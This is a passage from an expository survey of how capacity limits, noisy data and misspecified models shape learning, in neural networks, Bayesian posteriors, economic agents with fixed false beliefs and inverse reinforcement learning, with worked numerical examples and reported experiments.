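In other mixtures, longer training barely helps. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed similar biographies with educational web pages. When 320,000 biographies made up 10% to 25% of the text, networks with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts. Recall began to improve steadily only above 30%. Networks with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the text, but about 80% of them at 40%.

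When biographies made up 20% of the training text, the smaller network still recalled almost nothing after training on each one about 3,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks had nearly recovered after 1,000 exposures, even though a smaller share of their training text was useful. This is probably because their junk text contained almost nothing the network could learn, while web pages contain far more learnable structure than a small network can store. The web pages therefore take up capacity that could otherwise store the biographies, however long training lasts.

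Gu and colleagues explain the threshold with an ideal learner that spends each bit of capacity where it lowers the total loss most. Let r be the biographies' share of the text and p the frequency of each fact within the biographies. One more bit of capacity spent on facts lowers the loss by

r × p

while one more bit spent on web text lowers it by

(1 − r) × (the rate at which the web-text loss falls as capacity grows)

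The gain from learning more of the web text shrinks as the network grows, because a larger network has already learned the most useful patterns in it. Until the network reaches a certain size, every bit of its capacity is better used on web text than on the facts. The facts are all equally frequent, so they all become worth storing at about the same network size, and recall jumps instead of rising gradually.

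The theory also predicts how often a fact must appear before a network of a given size learns it. If the loss on web text falls as a power α of network size, the required frequency falls as the power 1 + α. Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283, so doubling the network should lower the required frequency by a factor of about 2.4. They also measured the exponent for the required frequency directly and found 1.152, which corresponds to a factor of 2.2.

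This account implies that discarding some of the facts can improve learning. If fewer biographies fill the same share of the text, each fact appears more often and may pass the threshold. With a 410-million-parameter network, keeping a random quarter of the biographies raised accuracy from near zero to 23.5%, and keeping 56% raised it to 39.8%, but keeping 62.5% left it near zero. Rewriting facts compactly has a similar effect without discarding any. In further training on Wikipedia biographies, adding short entries with a name, birth date and occupation increased the number of learned facts 20-fold. The added entries were equal to 30% of the original biographies' length.

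In the paired-bits example, the learner rejected the copying rule because its hypothesis was wrong about the first bit. Here, the network could store any one of these facts without being wrong about the web pages. It leaves them out because its space is limited, and learning them would hurt its performance elsewhere more than it would help.

### Noise that does little harm

Networks often tolerate a lot of noise. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained networks with the same design as GPT-2, an early language model, on web text mixed with random tokens. When random tokens made up 20% of the training data, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. To explain this, they assume that noise and clean text never overlap, so the network can make poor forecasts for the noise without changing its forecasts for clean text. Allen-Zhu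 and Li's junk was much harder to separate from the useful text because it used the same sentences.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether low-quality text harms a large enough network. They started with 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text and added up to eight times as much text from documents whose words they had shuffled. A network with 15 million parameters did worse with any amount of shuffled text. A network with 330 million parameters, given enough training, did better with the added text than without it in every condition except the most extreme, where its loss was still falling when training stopped. The shuffled documents still show which words tend to occur together, and a larger network can apparently use this information without learning the wrong word order.

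When trained on twice as much shuffled text as ordinary text, the larger network had a lower average loss on whole documents than the network trained without shuffled text, but this advantage disappeared on the first token of each document. At that point there is no evidence of whether the words are in order, so the network has to make the same prediction for both kinds of document.

Mohri and colleagues illustrate the role of capacity with a linear model that learns several tasks with non-overlapping inputs. The model's rank limits how many independent patterns it can represent. Suppose two equally strong patterns affect different outputs, with a junk pattern in 90% of the data and a useful one in the other 10%. A rank-1 model has the lowest loss when it learns the junk pattern perfectly and the useful one not at all, while a rank-2 model learns both, so the junk does no harm.

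They also found that networks with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of five filtered versions. For a full web crawl of 240 trillion tokens, however, they project that unfiltered text would become the better choice only at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times the estimate they cite for the largest training runs.

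These results are compatible with those of Gu and colleagues, partly because the two teams measured different things. Mohri and colleagues mostly measured average loss on general text, which rare facts barely affect. A network can do well on that measure without learning any of the facts in a small, specialized source.

Wrong labels are a harder test than junk text because they are attached to the same inputs as the right ones. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits on data with 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The networks still classified more than 90% of test images correctly.

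This is possible because the correct label is still the most common one. Of 101 labels for a given digit, one is correct by design and about 10 of the 100 random ones are correct by chance, which makes about 11 correct labels against about 10 for each of the nine wrong digits. A network that learns these frequencies accurately will therefore choose the right answer. But the lead is so small that, for a single type of image, it takes about 19,000 labels to reach three standard errors. Consistent with this, Rolnick and colleagues found that networks need considerably more data as the noise increases.

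Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove a general version of this result for networks whose estimated probabilities converge to the true ones. With K classes and errors spread evenly over the wrong labels, such networks approach the best possible accuracy as long as the fraction of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K. For ten digits the limit is 90%, slightly above the roughly 89% of labels that are wrong in the example above.

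Noise is therefore fairly harmless if the network can tell it apart from good data and has enough capacity to store what it learns from the noise, or if the right answer is still the most common one wherever the network can't tell them apart. Systematic errors can do more harm. Mohri and colleagues expect that a network trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn the wrong capital, and there would be no reason to expect a larger network to do better. They found few such contradictions in a small sample of web text.

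### Moving backgrounds

Agents that learn from images face a similar competition for capacity. Many of them use a world model, a network that compresses past images into a short internal state and predicts future states and rewards from it. The agent then trains on these predictions. In the Dreamer family of agents, the network also has to reconstruct each image from the internal state, so every pixel counts towards the loss whether or not it matters for the task. Suppose a robot arm covers 2% of the image and all pixels start with the same loss. Cutting the background's loss by 1% then lowers the total loss as much as cutting the arm's loss by 49%.

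On three simulated movement tasks, *Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) compared Dreamer with two agents that do not reconstruct images. One, InfoMax, learns to pick out the true future image from a set of alternatives, using features of small patches. The other predicts a slowly changing encoding of the future image. On plain backgrounds, all three performed about equally well. With natural videos playing in the background, InfoMax did much better than the other two on every task, and Dreamer made little progress.

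The third agent also failed with natural videos. It failed even with coloured balls bouncing in the background, where Dreamer still learned something. Li suggests that this agent could meet its training objective by tracking the balls. Removing reconstruction is therefore not enough if the new objective also rewards predicting the background. Li's experiments were small, with three runs per condition.

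*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ties the objective more closely to the task. In its system, VIBES, the internal state has to predict the reward and the next internal state as accurately as they could be predicted from the full history. A limit on how much information the state can hold encourages the network to discard everything else. On six tasks with background videos, changing colours and a moving camera, VIBES averaged a score of 701, compared with 277 for DreamerV3, a recent version of Dreamer.

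DreamerV3 also differs from VIBES in its architecture, so a fairer comparison is with a version of VIBES that reconstructs images. That version scored 417, which suggests that the objective accounts for much of the difference. The effect varied by task. Reconstruction made almost no difference on a running task, and on a walking task the version with reconstruction had the higher average score (639 against 574). Freed and colleagues do not determine why.

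Another experiment tested robot arms in front of photographs of real rooms, with the same photograph kept throughout each attempt. The last column of the table shows how often images with similar internal states had the same background. If the internal states did not depend on the background, the backgrounds would match about 1% of the time.

| Agent | Learned parameters | Score, lifting a cube | Score, turning a faucet | Same background |
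|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, small | 0.7 million | 435 | 105 | Not reported |
| DreamerV3, larger | 10.5 million | 607 | 851 | 41% on both tasks |
| VIBES | 3.3 million | 562 | 757 | 8% and 6% |

The larger DreamerV3 did at least as well as VIBES, though the differences were not statistically significant. Its internal states still depended heavily on the background, but it apparently had enough capacity to also represent the task. This matches the finding that larger language models tolerate junk text. The small DreamerV3's failure is weaker evidence that the background used up its capacity, because Freed and colleagues did not report how a network of that size performs on a plain background.

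Reconstruction can also be useful when much of the image matters. Hauri and Zenke (2026) note in *Dreamer-CDP* that earlier agents without reconstruction did worse than Dreamer in Crafter, a survival game. Their agent, which predicts its internal representations instead of pixels, matches Dreamer there. A loss designed for one quantity can discard information needed for another. Freed and colleagues point out that VIBES discards whatever does not affect its current reward, so it has to learn a new representation if the reward changes.

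### Cold posteriors

A Bayesian neural network averages the forecasts of many settings of its parameters, weighted by the posterior. The regression simulations with uneven noise suggested giving the data less weight than Bayes' rule does. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that Bayesian networks improved with the opposite adjustment. They used

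cold posterior ∝ (likelihood × prior)^(1/T)

with a temperature T below 1. Setting T = 0.1 counts every observation ten times and sharpens the prior in the same way, whereas ordinary tempering changes only the likelihood.

Wenzel and colleagues tested one network that classifies small photographs and another that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. With ordinary Bayes (T = 1), both did worse than a single network trained in the standard way. The image classifier improved markedly at temperatures below 0.1, and the benefit persisted down to 0.0001. For film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. The benefit of low temperatures grew with the size of the network. It did not appear on artificial data drawn from the model and prior, where ordinary Bayes should in theory be best.

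One explanation for why cooling helps, from Aitchison's *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020), is that standard image collections keep only pictures whose labels people agree on. Suppose three people label an ambiguous picture, and each says "cat" with probability 0.8 and "dog" with probability 0.2. If the collection keeps the picture only when all three agree, its label is "cat" 98.5% of the time. A label in the collection then carries as much evidence as three separate labels, but the usual likelihood counts it only once, and cooling makes up for the missing weight.

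Another explanation is data augmentation, the practice of training on flipped or shifted copies of each picture. The likelihood still counts each picture once, although the copies contain extra information. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) reran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation and found no cold posterior effect. They also used a much more accurate sampling method, which on one image data set took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data. With this method, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss on film reviews. In *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) likewise conclude that the effect nearly disappears without augmentation, including in all of Wenzel and colleagues' examples.

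Data augmentation cannot fully explain the cold posterior effect. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, built augmentation into a proper likelihood, and the effect remained. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, produced the effect separately with selected data, with augmentation and with a bad prior, and they doubt that it usually has a single cause. The standard prior is a plausible cause, because when Wenzel and colleagues drew networks from it at random, each network favoured the same few classes for almost every picture. But changing the prior's width did not remove the effect.

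In the selection and augmentation explanations, an error in one part of a model affects another. The network may contain an excellent classifier, but the likelihood misdescribes how the labels arose, so the posterior stays spread over worse classifiers. Here the learner underfits, whereas in the regression simulations it overfitted. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that misspecification produces a cold posterior effect only when the ordinary posterior underfits. The two pieces of advice therefore apply to different errors.

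The cold posterior effect also depends on how the posterior is approximated. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) compared seven approximation methods and four families of priors on three image datasets, without data augmentation. Changing the family of priors made little difference. The effect was strong for methods that treat every parameter as independent and normally distributed, and weaker for methods that train several interacting networks. A possible reason, from earlier work by Odgers and colleagues, is that the independence assumption can make predictions too spread out, which cooling partly corrects. Cheng and colleagues kept each prior's settings fixed and did only limited tuning, so better-designed priors might still matter.

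This also helps reconcile their results with those of Izmailov and colleagues. Removing augmentation may be enough to eliminate the effect when the sampling is very accurate, but a crude approximation can bring it back. In that case, better performance at a different temperature is weak evidence about whether the model itself is wrong.

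## Learners that act on one fixed false belief

In most of the cases so far, the learner's beliefs did not affect the data it received. But people act on what they learn, and their actions affect what they observe next. In *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018) study a learner of this kind that is certain of one false belief.

Their agent overestimates its own ability and never revises that belief. In each period it chooses an action and observes an output, which depends on the action, the agent's ability, an unknown outside quantity called the fundamental, and noise. The agent then updates its beliefs about the fundamental by Bayes' rule. For example, a manager who overestimates their own ability is disappointed by the team's results and concludes that the other members are less able than expected. The manager takes over more of their work,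 and the results get worse, which seems to confirm the manager's low opinion of the team.

### An agent that overrates itself by one unit

Suppose that, apart from noise,

output = ability + fundamental − (effort − fundamental)²/8

Effort works best when it matches the fundamental. Suppose the true ability and the true fundamental are both 0, but the agent is certain that its ability is 1.

If the agent's effort stays at 0, which is the best possible level, output averages 0. An agent that believes the fundamental is φ expects output of 1 + φ − φ²/8. This equals the actual average of 0 when φ is −0.90, so the agent comes to underestimate the fundamental by 0.90.

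When the agent can choose its effort, it sets effort equal to its estimate of the fundamental. This lowers output, so the agent has to form a new estimate. The table assumes that the agent keeps each effort level long enough to learn the average output at that level.

| Effort | Actual average output | New estimate of the fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.90 |
| −0.90 | −0.10 | −1.10 |
| −1.10 | −0.15 | −1.15 |
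| −1.17 (limit) | −0.17 | −1.17 |

With effort fixed at 0, output is 1 lower than the agent expected. It attributes 0.90 of this shortfall to a poor fundamental and 0.10 to its own effort, which it now considers too high. Once the agent sets effort to match its estimate of the fundamental, it sees no mismatch and loses the second explanation. But the real mismatch lowers output by 0.17. The agent then blames the fundamental for both the missing ability and this loss, so the error in its estimate grows to 1.17.

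Heidhues and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the best action depends in opposite ways on ability and the fundamental, or does not depend on ability, provided the fixed action is at or above the true optimum. They also show that the agent ends up further from the truth when mistakes reduce output more. Changing the 8 in the formula to a 5 raises the final error from 1.17 to 1.38. If each unit of mismatch reduces output by 0.9 units, an agent that overrates itself by 1 ends up with an error of 10 and loses 9 units of output each period.

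### When learning corrects itself

An agent that underrates itself by 1 makes the same errors in the opposite order. With effort fixed at 0, it overestimates the fundamental by 1.17. When it acts on this estimate, output falls, so the agent concludes that it was too optimistic and its error shrinks to 0.90. In this version of the model, neither the final error nor the lost output can exceed the amount by which the agent underrates itself.

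Overconfidence can also be harmless in the long run. Suppose a team's output depends on the agent's effort and the team's total ability. An agent that overrates itself by 1 will underrate its teammates by 1, but it learns the correct total and chooses the right effort. The false belief doesn't harm its decisions because the data can't separate the agent's ability from that of its teammates.

When the agent makes bad decisions, it may have no reason to notice. At the final estimate of −1.17, output is on average exactly what it expects, and Heidhues and colleagues prove that the leftover variation also looks like ordinary noise. The agent could discover the problem only by acting differently. If it returned to an effort of 0, it would expect an average output of −0.34 and get 0. But it considers that effort a mistake, so it has no reason to try it.

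### Berk–Nash equilibrium

The final estimate is a pseudo-true parameter, but the data that determine it now depend on the agent's actions. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined the Berk–Nash equilibrium for this situation in 2016. In this equilibrium, the agent's action is the best one given its beliefs, and those beliefs put all their weight on the parameters with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, given the data that the action produces. In the example, an effort of −1.17 and an estimate of −1.17 meet both conditions.

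Learning does not always converge to an equilibrium of this kind. Heidhues and colleagues prove convergence for their model under regularity conditions, but they cite an earlier example by Yaw Nyarko in which a misspecified agent's beliefs never settle. Even in equilibrium, an error does not always spread to the agent's other beliefs. Ghosh (2025), in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning*, describes an agent that wrongly assumes that the shocks to a changing quantity are normally distributed. The agent still learns correctly how strongly each value of the quantity depends on the one before.

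### False beliefs about groups and about chance

One fixed false belief can distort others even if the learner only watches. In *Overconfidence and Prejudice* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2019), a person explains everyone's success by merit, discrimination for or against their group, and noise. The person is certain of an inflated view of their own merit and also sees noisy but unbiased evidence about discrimination. If they overrate their merit by 1, their long-run error about discrimination in favour of their own group is

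−v ÷ (u + v)

where u is the variance of the noise in their own success and v is the variance of the noise in the evidence about discrimination. If the variances are equal, the person believes that discrimination costs their group 0.5 more than it does. They then overrate the merit of other members by 0.5, because those members seem to have succeeded despite greater obstacles.

Better information can increase the person's error about discrimination. If personal success becomes a more reliable measure of merit, so that u falls to a quarter of v, chance explains less of the person's disappointment and the error rises to 0.8. More accurate evidence about discrimination reduces the error, but if the person belongs to several groups, it can increase their errors about the other groups.

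He (2018), in *Mislearning from Censored Data*, finds a vicious circle that starts from a false belief about chance. Managers interview candidates one at a time and stop when they find a good one. They believe in the gambler's fallacy, so after a weak candidate they expect a strong one. Their records include a second interview only when the first candidate was weak. The second candidates are only average, so the disappointed managers conclude that the pool is poor.

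Suppose candidates' quality has a standard deviation of 1, and managers expect the second candidate to make up for half of the first one's shortfall. If they interview a second candidate only when the first is below average, the rejected first candidates average 0.80 below the mean, and the managers underestimate the quality of second candidates by 0.40. If this leads them to accept first candidates down to 0.4 below the mean, the rejected ones average 1.07 below it, and the underestimate grows to 0.53. If the managers always saw a second candidate, the good and bad first candidates would balance out and the estimate would be correct.

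### Experiments with people

In *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?*, Marray, Krishna and Tang (2020) tested the theory of Heidhues and colleagues on an online labour platform. They recruited 226 people and kept 189 after attention checks. Each person answered five sets of eight verbal reasoning questions. A computerised marker gave credit for only half of the correct answers. Participants knew that it rejected a fixed share of correct answers but not how large that share was, and they saw only their total mark.

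After each round, participants bid for the chance to take another test on which every correct answer would count. The researchers used the bid to work out how many questions a person thought they could answer correctly, then divided the person's mark by this number to estimate their belief about the marker. After the first round, about four fifths of participants overestimated how many correct answers they had, and the researchers classified them as overconfident.

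The theory predicts that overconfident people will blame the marker, conclude that effort is poorly rewarded, and try less. The time they spent on the questions fell by 14 seconds more per round than other participants' time did, but this is weak evidence because the standard error was 9 seconds. In the researchers' preferred statistical model, overconfident participants' estimate of the share of correct answers that earned credit fell by 0.01 per round, or 0.05 over the experiment. A direct comparison of the first and fifth rounds showed no significant fall, although the estimates in rounds two to four were each about 0.04 below the first.

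Most of the pessimism was present after one round, when the overconfident participants' estimates averaged about 0.32, compared with the true 0.5. This fits a theory in which beliefs move most in the first step, but the measurement may also have produced it, since anyone who bids high for any reason appears to think the marker is harsh. Among the other participants, Marray and colleagues found no clear sign of the self-correction the theory predicts.

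A laboratory experiment at the University of Bonn gives stronger evidence because it had a control condition that removed the effect of actions on feedback. Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, gave 171 men an intelligence test and asked them to estimate their rank. The men then had four attempts to guess each of several hidden numbers between −10 and 10. Apart from a little noise, their feedback rose and fell with

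28.6 × (rank, from 0 to 1) + number − 0.48 × (distance between guess and number)

Participants had tables showing which ranks and numbers fitted the feedback, so they did not need to do the arithmetic. In the control rounds, the feedback always reflected their first guess, whatever they guessed later.

For someone who overrates their rank by 10 percentage points and never changes their mind, the formula implies an error of 1.9 after the first feedback and 5.5 eventually. For someone who underrates their rank by the same amount, the error starts at 5.5 and falls to 1.9. The table shows how far the average guess moved from the truth, relative to the first guess.

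| | Second guess | Third guess | Fourth guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, new feedback each time | −3.7 | −4.2 | −4.5 |
| Overconfident, control | −3.4 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Underconfident, new feedback each time | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Underconfident, control | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

New feedback made overconfident participants more wrong and underconfident ones less wrong, as the theory predicts. The 13 participants who had judged their rank correctly showed neither pattern. But the overconfident participants' errors were about 40% smaller than predicted, mainly because these participants did not keep their beliefs about themselves completely fixed. On average, they overrated their rank by 29 percentage points before the task and by 17 afterwards.

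Participants were more willing to learn when the feedback did not threaten their pride. In a second experiment with 155 men, the feedback depended on another person's rank. Those who had overrated that person ended with smaller errors about the number than those who had overrated themselves, and more of them corrected their view of the rank (27% compared with 18%).

In *Mental Models and Endogenous Learning* (Özyılmaz, 2023), participants received far more feedback, investing in a project of unknown quality over 1,000 periods. Their profit also depended on their score in an intelligence test. About a third were certain that their score was higher than it was. These participants became too pessimistic about the project and invested less and less, as the theory predicts. But choosing their own investments made them no more pessimistic than receiving feedback from a fixed investment did.

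The predicted difference may have been small. In Özyılmaz's model, a person whose ability is 40 but who is certain that it is 60 eventually estimates the quality of a project, which is actually 50, at 40.0 if they choose their own investments. The estimate is 40.9 if the feedback comes from the best investment and 43.8 if it comes from the largest possible investment. However, Özyılmaz found that people who chose their own investments departed sharply from the Bayesian prediction, while those with fixed feedback did not. Both groups became less overconfident, and the change appeared larger among those who chose for themselves, though this difference was not statistically significant.

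Together, the experiments support the theory's prediction about which way people drift, at least when they are overconfident. They also suggest that its main assumption, that the false belief never changes, is too strong for most people. The theory therefore probably overstates how far people drift in settings like these, where they can easily reconsider their own ability.

### Switching to another model

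An agent might escape a false belief by comparing its model with a rival. In *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), an agent uses one model at a time and switches to the other when the likelihood ratio in the other's favor exceeds a fixed threshold above 1.

An agent may keep its wrong model even after comparing it with the true one. In the worked example, an agent that has settled on −1.17 predicts the distribution of its output perfectly. The true model can't predict those data any better, so the evidence for it over the wrong model stops growing. Ba proves that a wrong model has a chance of surviving against every possible rival if and only if it has an equilibrium with perfect predictions that the agent can reach and stay in.

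The agent must also start with beliefs concentrated near that equilibrium. If its initial beliefs are more spread out, the model predicts badly while the agent is still learning, and the agent can switch to a rival that predicts better. Adding more rivals does not necessarily help, because with enough of them, one may fit the noise well enough to displace even a true model.

Ba finds that overconfidence is more likely than underconfidence to survive such comparisons, because an overconfident agent's beliefs about the fundamental reinforce themselves, while an underconfident agent's beliefs move back towards the truth. Extreme pessimism about the stock market is similarly more likely to persist than extreme optimism, because pessimists stay out of the market and see nothing that contradicts them, while optimists trade and learn from the results.

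### When the learner has not ruled out the truth

Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, prove that a false belief can last even when the agent's model is correct and gives the truth positive prior density. In their main example, an advertiser's sales are

sales = α + β × spending + noise

The advertiser is uncertain about the baseline α and the return β. Its cost is half the square of its spending, so profit is highest when spending equals β. Each period, the advertiser therefore spends its current estimate of β.

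Suppose α and β are both 10. An advertiser that believes the baseline is 19 and the return is 9 will spend 9 and expect sales of 19 + 81 = 100. Actual sales average 10 + 90 = 100, so nothing seems wrong. To separate the baseline from the return, the advertiser needs to see sales at different levels of spending, but its spending varies only when its estimate changes.

This variation dies out too soon. Near a settled belief, each observation multiplies the gap between current and average past spending by a random factor. The factor averages about 1, but multiplying a number repeatedly by such factors tends to shrink it. For instance, 1.5 and 0.5 average 1, but their product is 0.75. As the gap shrinks, each observation reveals less about β, so the estimate moves less and the next gap tends to be smaller. The total information about β therefore stays finite.

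Kaji and colleagues prove that, for almost every true value of α and β, such an advertiser settles on a wrong estimate of the return with probability 1. The advertiser could work this out in advance from its own model and spending rule. They also simulated 2,000 advertisers that started with identical beliefs centred on the true values and differed only in the random noise in their data. After 5,000 periods, 56% overestimated their baseline and 44% underestimated it. Overconfidence and underconfidence can therefore arise by chance, without the fixed belief that Heidhues and colleagues assume.

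This is consistent with the guarantee that a learner with a correct model forecasts well. The advertiser correctly forecasts its sales at the amount it spends, but its forecasts are wrong for amounts it no longer tries. It needs correct forecasts for those amounts to choose better.

The result covers any rule that changes the action smoothly with the learner's beliefs, if the action also responds to changes in β that leave the predicted outcome the same. Automated bidding and pricing systems that maximize each period's profit can meet both conditions. A rule that keeps predicted sales at a fixed target does not respond to such changes in β, and a learner that follows it may well discover the truth. Deliberately varying the budget would also let the advertiser learn both numbers. For an agent that is certain of a false value for its ability, the same variation would reveal only that something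 in its model does not fit the data.

### Inferring people's goals from their behaviour

A similar problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where a machine learning system infers what people want from what they do. The learner needs a behavioural model, meaning an assumption about how goals lead to choices. If that assumption is wrong and stays fixed, the learner's estimate of the goals shifts to compensate, just as the overconfident agent's estimate of the fundamental did.

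Suppose a person gives next year's benefits half the weight of today's, and is indifferent between a treat worth 1 now and a health improvement next year. The improvement must be worth 2 to them. A learner that assumes a weight of 0.9 will estimate that value as only 1.11. If the learner later chooses between giving the person the improvement next year and giving them a treat worth 1.5 at the same time, it will pick the treat. Watching more choices of the same kind would only make it more certain of the wrong value.

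A learner that tries to avoid this error by learning the behavioural model and the goals together cannot separate them from behaviour alone, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018. If someone always chooses tea over coffee, they may be choosing well and prefer tea, choosing as badly as possible and prefer coffee, or following a habit that has nothing to do with their preferences. In general, for any behaviour and any set of goals, some way of choosing would produce that behaviour from those goals.

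A preference for simple explanations does not solve this. Let K be the length of the shortest program that describes something. Any explanation that combines a way of choosing with a set of goals also generates the behaviour, so

K(explanation) ≥ K(behaviour) − constant

But a few extra lines can turn a program for the behaviour into an explanation in which the person chooses perfectly and their only goal is to do exactly what they do. This explanation is therefore at most a constant longer than the shortest possible one. So is the one in which the person chooses as badly as possible and has the opposite goal. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs some assumptions, not drawn from observed behaviour, about how people's choices relate to their goals. In O'Hagan's machine example, the data likewise could not separate the efficiency from the discrepancy without outside knowledge.

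How accurate these assumptions must be depends on how strongly behaviour responds to goals. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan showed in 2022 that a small error in the behavioural model can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred goals. For example, if raising the value of an option from 0 to 100 increases the predicted chance of choosing it only from 50% to 51%, an unnoticed habit that adds one percentage point would change the inferred value by 100.

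More encouragingly, they proved that if the log likelihood is sufficiently curved in the parameters that describe the goals, the error in the inferred goals grows at most in proportion to the error in the behavioural model. For example, if the log odds of choosing one drink over another equal the difference in their value, a habit that adds 0.1 to the log odds shifts the inferred difference by only 0.1. Their experiments on control tasks, with simulated and human behaviour, supported this analysis.

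In work published in 2023, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied which errors leave the learner's conclusions intact. Boltzmann rationality, a common model of behaviour, assumes that people choose better actions more often, and its temperature controls how random their choices are. If the learner assumes the wrong temperature, it gets the strength of every preference wrong by the same factor but still gets the order of preferences right.

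The Boltzmann model also tolerates much larger errors if the learner only needs to know which course of action is best. The only requirement is that the person's most frequent action in each situation is the best one for their goals. The inferred goals then make the same actions best, so the learner recommends the right behaviour even if the person's mistakes follow a completely different pattern from the one it assumes. But Skalse and Abate found that standard behavioural models do not tolerate a wrong assumption about how people weigh the future or about what their actions lead to.

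In a 2024 follow-up, Skalse and Abate measured the resulting errors and concluded that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred goals. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' result because their bound applies only when different goals produce clearly different behaviour. Skalse and Abate allow a much wider range of goals, including very different ones that lead to almost the same behaviour in the situations the learner has observed.
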